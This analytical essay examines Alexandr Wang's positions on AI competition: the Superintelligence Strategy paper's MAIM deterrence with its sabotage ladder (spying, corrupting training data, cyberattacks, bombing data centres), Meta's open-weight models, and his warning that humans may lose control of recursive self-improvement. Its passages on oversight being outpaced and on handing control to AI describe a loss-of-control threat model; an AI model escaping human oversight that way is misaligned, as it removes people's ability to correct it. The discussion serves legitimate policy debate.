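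Albergotti (2025) noted in *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* that the United States and China are both spending heavily on drones and missiles that can find and destroy targets. The American government has also resisted outside limits. According to Knight (2026) in *AI JOE*, Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models in autonomous weapons under a contract worth roughly $200 million, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused. So a warning about weapons China might field applies to the United States too.

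Wang's own position allows some use of these weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it less important for humans to approve every minor engagement than to explicitly approve severe or escalatory attacks. This standard is defensible, but looser than what most people would understand by "human oversight".

### The case against a bid for monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about the third claim, that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. It describes this happening through what it calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces better AI. If 10,000 copies of an AI each did world-class research at 100 times human speed, and overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would still take just a year.

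A country with that lead might learn to track every nuclear submarine or shoot down nearly every incoming missile. Its rivals could then no longer retaliate against a nuclear attack, giving it what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a strategic monopoly. The country might also lose control of its AI, which the paper considers the likely outcome of a recursion run at full speed with existing safeguards.

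The tenfold figure is an assumption, and research could slow down while all those copies waited for chips or experiments. Even if AI designed a missile shield, the paper concedes that building it might still depend on a country's existing factories, which would give rivals time to respond. Dominance is therefore possible but not assured, though the possibility would be almost enough to alarm a cautious government.

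Hendrycks and colleagues reject three ways of dealing with the danger. A hands-off strategy would let companies sell chips to anyone and publish the weights of any model, making them available even to terrorists who want help with a bioweapon. A voluntary moratorium would ask armies to forgo the capabilities they most want, with no reliable way to check that the other side had done the same. A monopoly strategy would have the United States build superintelligence first in a new Manhattan Project, as a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024. Satellites would easily spot the site, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait for the result.

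### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each state deters its rivals from seeking a monopoly by threatening to sabotage the attempt. A state first has to detect a dangerous project. It then makes clear that it will act unless the project stops or accepts inspection, and if that fails, it can climb a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

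1. Spy on the developers' offices, phones and messages.
2. Sabotage the project secretly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack its computers, cooling or power supply with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres or their power plants.
5. Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side threatened to answer a nuclear attack with devastating retaliation. A state practising MAIM instead has to act before its rival's project succeeds, based on a guess about what the project will become.

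Two other aims accompany deterrence. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, mostly by treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would record every transfer, inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, and the chips could report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. Competitiveness means making chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, securing a supply of drones, and making it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate.

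Suppose country A is training a system that might start recursive self-improvement, and its rival B finds out. On an invented scale, B assigns a loss of 100 to A losing control of the system, 60 to A gaining a monopoly, and 80 to a war with A. B's analysts estimate a 10% chance that A loses control and a 20% chance that it gains a monopoly. B's expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.10 × 100 + 0.20 × 60 = 22.

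B's hackers have a 40% chance of stopping the project and a 2% chance of starting a war. Hacking saves 0.40 × 22 = 8.8 and costs 0.02 × 80 = 1.6, for a net gain of 7.2. Missiles have an 80% chance of stopping the project but a 30% chance of starting a war, so they save 17.6 and cost 24. B should hack and leave the missiles alone. Two changes could alter that:

| Situation | Expected cost of waiting | Net gain from hacking | Net gain from missiles |
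|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 22 | 7.2 | −6.4 |
| Chance of monopoly rises to 40% | 34 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| The same, but better security cuts the hackers' chance to 5% | 34 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

In the last row, B fires the missiles. A's improved computer security has made a physical attack more likely, which helps explain why the paper recommends that states get better at cyberattacks and advises against trying to make AI companies impenetrable to a superpower. Inspections could make an attack less likely. If they persuaded B that each disaster had only a 1% chance, B's expected loss from waiting would be 1.6, and even hacking would be a worse choice than waiting.

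The example assumes that a successful attack ends the project, which makes MAIM look more effective than it may be. In practice, A might restart from a backup a few months later, angrier and better defended.

### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to say when an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects AGI as a threshold because people use the term so loosely, and proposes watching for specific capabilities instead, including fully autonomous AI research. These are better thresholds, but a laboratory can automate its research one task at a time, and two governments could easily disagree about when it had become fully autonomous. To address this, the paper proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report whether a site is breaking the rules without revealing its secrets, though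 it acknowledges that this technology is speculative.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project by hiding it or spreading it across many sites. They argue that satellites can find large data centres and that spies can get into most AI companies with a single unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

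Those replies work best if dangerous AI needs an enormous amount of compute in one place. Two months after the paper came out, Wang said at CSIS that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had matched leading American models using far less compute. If he was right, a dangerous project might be small enough to hide. The paper allows for AI development becoming less centralised, but only in the "far future".

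Escalation worries smaller powers and superpowers alike, since the side under attack may not accept that the attack was limited. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that rivals agree on an escalation ladder in advance, put data centres far from cities and rely on cyberattacks, and it describes bombing as "likely unnecessary". But hidden sabotage is a poor way to show resolve, because if a training run fails and the developers blame a software bug, nobody learns that the rival is serious.

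Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, so the episode doesn't show how a nuclear power would react to a peacetime strike meant to stop a superintelligence project. The Pentagon's plans are more informative. It intends to build large training centres on federal land and small units that are easy to move and replace. This is a natural response to such attacks, but MAIM depends on the most important AI projects staying vulnerable.

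"Superintelligence Strategy" denies advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and likens its account of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to Cold War analysts' descriptions of nuclear deterrence. That is only partly convincing, because the paper also recommends that states expand their means of sabotage. It is also inconsistent about whether MAIM exists yet. The abstract says MAIM "already" describes the situation between AI superpowers, while an appendix describes something that "may soon exist". The difference matters because, as the paper says, deterrence works only if each side knows that the other is ready to act.

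### Winning without a monopoly

In January 2025, Wang told Trump that America must win the AI war. In March, he co-wrote a paper whose conclusion recommends shifting focus away from "winning the race to superintelligence".

A government could follow both Wang's letter and the paper, even though they seem to conflict. None of the letter's five steps required America to be the only country with superintelligence, and the paper advises superpowers to compete over chips and drones instead of trying to be the only state with capable AI.

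It would have trouble convincing China, however. A data centre built to make the economy more productive looks much the same in satellite images as one built for a recursion, so Beijing would have to judge American intentions partly from what influential Americans say. Talk of a war that America must win makes Beijing more likely to suspect a recursion. At CSIS, Wang described the stakes as economic and military strength and said that there "might be some winner-take-all sort of dynamic". The paper responds to the same fear, but it proposes that rivals prevent anyone from gaining that kind of dominance.

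Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wrote that powerful corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at eventually building superintelligence. Three months later, Wang joined Meta to lead its effort to build superintelligence.

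## Posts from Meta: open models and the warning about superintelligence

After joining Meta, Wang still treated AI as a contest between countries, though he now had his own models competing in it. On 15 October 2026, he wrote in a post ending "america!" that Meta's Muse Spark Open was the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

He claimed only the American title. The best open-weight models in the world were Chinese.

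### Open weights as a national scoreboard

People compare countries by their open-weight models partly because anyone can test them. A laboratory can keep its best closed model private, but researchers anywhere can download an open one and run the same benchmarks on it. Open models are also easy to adopt in other countries. A hospital in Indonesia can run one on its own machines without sending patient records abroad, and once its engineers have adapted the model, they have a reason to stay with that developer's later versions. If winning means persuading other countries to build on American technology, as Wang suggested in Doha, a free Chinese model that beats the free American ones makes winning harder.

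A ranking of open-weight models is a poor guide to which country leads overall, though. In *AI #197*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) assumed in passing in early December that closed models from American companies were well ahead, but he didn't measure the gap. The ranking also reflects business choices, because a company that charges for access to its best model would lose revenue by giving the weights away. A weak American open model therefore doesn't mean that American engineers couldn't build a better one.

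The post is in tension with *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper Wang co-wrote that opposes letting companies publish the weights of any model they like. Wang can hold both positions if Muse Spark Open is too weak to be dangerous. But a company competing to have the most capable open model will face constant pressure to publish stronger models.

Meta's deal to buy Manus also made the American and Chinese sides of the AI race look less separate. The founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved the company to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry responded in January 2026 by opening a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. China was now applying its export rules to an American buyer, after three years of US limits on what Chinese companies could buy from America.

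### The proof behind the warning

On 22 November, five weeks after the "america!" post, Wang published "Superintelligence is Arriving", an essay about humanity, on X. He wrote it in response to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released the proof two days earlier. He found it with the company's model Claude and presented it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. *« La superintelligence arrive »* (Sola, 2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its mathematics library, confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. Some early news reports called the proof unchecked even though it had already been confirmed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the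 proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In a passage that Lichtenberg quoted, Wang described the proof as the work of people helped by "an alien mind that we don't understand". He also called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis." *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the fullest summary of his reasoning. Wang dates the change to December 2024, when models began to do extremely well on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Models went from that contest to the Riemann hypothesis in less than two years. He adds that coding is nearly solved, and concludes that the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are probably solved too.

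Wang's main evidence is sound, and since it came from a competitor, he had little commercial reason to play it up. But it is evidence about a person and an AI working together. Alpöge wrote that he guided Claude through the proof before it began to leave him "in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

Sola questions how much success in mathematics tells us about other fields, since difficulty isn't a single scale on which every human activity has a place. A computer can check a formal proof, while a health policy has to work on real bodies and through institutions. Wang partly anticipates this objection when he says the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", where plumbing presumably means connecting models to the data and tools they need.

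But those obstacles could take up most of the time. Even if an AI designed a perfect drug tomorrow, doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait for the results. The atomic bomb is a strange comparison for someone from Los Alamos, because most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories for making uranium and plutonium. Better physicists would have saved some of that work, but the project would still have needed the factories.

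### Automating AI research

Wang then moves from mathematics to AI research. Lichtenberg reported that he considers AI research far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expects AI to become capable of doing all of it. That would make recursive self-improvement possible.

The inference has the same weakness as the general one, since proving a harder theorem doesn't guarantee skill at an easier but messier job. Still, AI research is a much better candidate for automation than medicine. The work happens on computers, many experiments finish in hours or days, and benchmarks show at least roughly whether a change helped. Wang may well be right about AI research even if he is wrong about how soon AI will transform biology.

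Sola's other objection is that nobody has shown such a loop can continue without limit, because laboratories also need chips, electricity, useful data and money. This weakens the case for an endless explosion of intelligence more than it weakens Wang's warning, which would still be serious if self-improvement ran for two years and then stopped.

### Could anyone stay in control?

Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field." The second phrase has no exact meaning, since nobody has a unit for measuring a thousandfold difference in intelligence. His view that such control is "hard to imagine" is an intuition, which other people may not share.

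Wang's reason is speed. According to Kanchwala, he warns that AI could accelerate nearly every field at a pace that people can't understand or monitor. Suppose a safety team needs a week to examine a new model, and automated research produces one every day. After four weeks the team has examined four of 28 models, and the newest was probably designed by a model that nobody had examined. The team could use AI to examine the models, but then it would need a way to know whether that AI is trustworthy.

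The computer scientist Boaz Barak favours a version of that solution. According to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Barak wants AI systems that follow human intentions to stay ahead of those that don't and to help people watch them. Mowshowitz replies that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

The word "unconstrained" leaves open the possibility that people could control self-improvement if they limited its speed, though Wang doesn't say what the limit should be.

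The warning was less of a change in Wang's views than it seemed. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, wrote that it was the first time the head of Meta's superintelligence effort had publicly said humanity might not stay in control. That may be true of his time at Meta, but *Superintelligence Strategy* had already treated loss of control as the likely result of a full-speed recursion three months before he took the job. Wang now expects models to be capable of fully autonomous AI research, which the paper proposed as one of the thresholds that might justify sabotage by a rival state.

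### Inevitability and "handover"

In the essay, Wang directs his sharpest criticism at his own industry, which he accuses of "a particular form of lazy thinking", the assumption that artificial superintelligence is bound to come and that the only question is how to build it safely. He also says society should not accept a "handover" to AI.

Some people in the industry hold the view he was attacking. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI laboratory who said that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and that humanity would end up ruled by AI. That person didn't want this outcome but preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found such views common there.

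Wang wants the industry to build technology that gives everyone "greater agency and empowerment", and thinks this will probably require "meaningfully different actions" from the whole industry. He doesn't say in the widely quoted passages what those actions are. Kanchwala notes that Wang also doesn't say whether Meta is on the "default path" he criticises.

Mowshowitz makes this complaint about AI leaders generally. He thinks most of them know that a handover would be unwelcome but have nothing better to offer, and he sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan." He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI at all. A wish for human empowerment doesn't easily answer his argument, because ministers could give up control gradually through decisions that each make sense. If a system understands the economy far better than any minister,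 a government that ignores its advice will do worse than one that follows it.

Wang may also have had a competitor in mind. Three days after the essay, Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against the idea that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems, a view it called common inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the accusation, and Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Opposing a handover had some commercial benefit for Meta, though that doesn't affect whether a handover would be bad.

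### Eight million views

The essay had more than 8 million views on X within half a day, according to a count cited by Lichtenberg. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called the situation "f—ing madness" and said elected officials should do everything they could to stop the labs from giving machines control. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more such warnings it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction".

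Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, shared the essay and told Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". The same day, Senator Cory Booker called for Congress to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement". Faisal reports that Ansari was already an original co-sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September. Wang gave her a useful quotation for a position she already held, but he hadn't asked for a halt himself.

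The bill would freeze the training and release of any model built with at least 10²⁵ calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and had written safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. Ten thousand H100 chips running at about 40% of their rated speed would reach 10²⁵ calculations in a month, so the freeze would cover a lot of ordinary commercial work. Neither version of the bill had cleared committee by late November.

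Wang replied to Favreau on X, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," and added that he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done. As examples, he cited Meta's months-long delay of Muse's launch, which Faisal attributed to safety concerns, and Zuckerberg's call for every laboratory, including Meta's, to use "the vast majority of compute towards serving people and customers" instead of recursive self-improvement.

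### Is Meta building what he warns of?

Wang runs Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely for AI. Lichtenberg notes that the company has raised the bottom of that range with every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January.

Delaying Muse is decent evidence in Wang's favour, because a delay costs money and helps competitors. The statement about compute is weaker, because it is a non-binding call and concerns the share of compute rather than the amount. Suppose a company uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for self-improvement. If it later has 1,000 units and uses 10% for self-improvement, it devotes the vast majority to customers, but the amount going to self-improvement has more than tripled, to 100 units. Serving customers is also how Meta makes money, so Zuckerberg was asking the industry to do something that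 suited him.

Wang could say that other laboratories would continue if Meta stopped. That is probably true, since the Riemann proof came from Anthropic. But the argument that someone will build superintelligence anyway is very close to the fatalism he calls lazy thinking. His defence is stronger if he believes that companies can change course together, as his appeal to the whole industry suggests.

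But there was already a proposal to do that. Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, with Sam Altman's support, and Zuckerberg rejected it. This seems to me a more serious problem for Wang than the spending. He may disagree with Zuckerberg in private, or have some other form of coordination in mind, but until he says what it is, Meta would have to do very little to heed his warning.

Zuckerberg had set out a different view in an essay that August. Platformer says he defined himself and Meta against the grim warnings of Altman and Amodei. He was surprised that AI developers' talk was so "filled with doom", and he proposed to keep power balanced by "delivering superintelligence to everyone." Wang's language about agency and empowerment is similar, but his fear is different. Wide distribution could stop one company or government from using AI to dominate the rest, but it doesn't obviously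 help if people can't control a superintelligence in the first place.

### The whole industry includes China

The passages of the essay that news outlets quoted discuss humanity and the AI industry and don't mention China. This is weak evidence that Wang has changed his mind about the AI war, because reporters had a more dramatic subject to quote. Meta hadn't stopped talking about China either, since Zuckerberg warned about it in August.

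Any case for Wang's proposal has to address China, whether or not Wang does. An American law can't stop a laboratory in Beijing from training a model, so a pause in the United States alone would give Chinese developers time to catch up, though they might gain less if they rely on copying American advances. A long pause would also give China more time to benefit from its other strengths. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap. In 2025, Wang had asked Trump for the cheapest energy in the world, and his concern about energy still looks justified.

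The alternative is an agreement. The United States and China held talks on AI in September and November 2026, so they at least had a place to discuss one. *Superintelligence Strategy* had dismissed a voluntary moratorium because neither side could reliably verify the other's compliance, and that problem remains. A limit on recursive self-improvement would be especially hard to verify because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running AI research.
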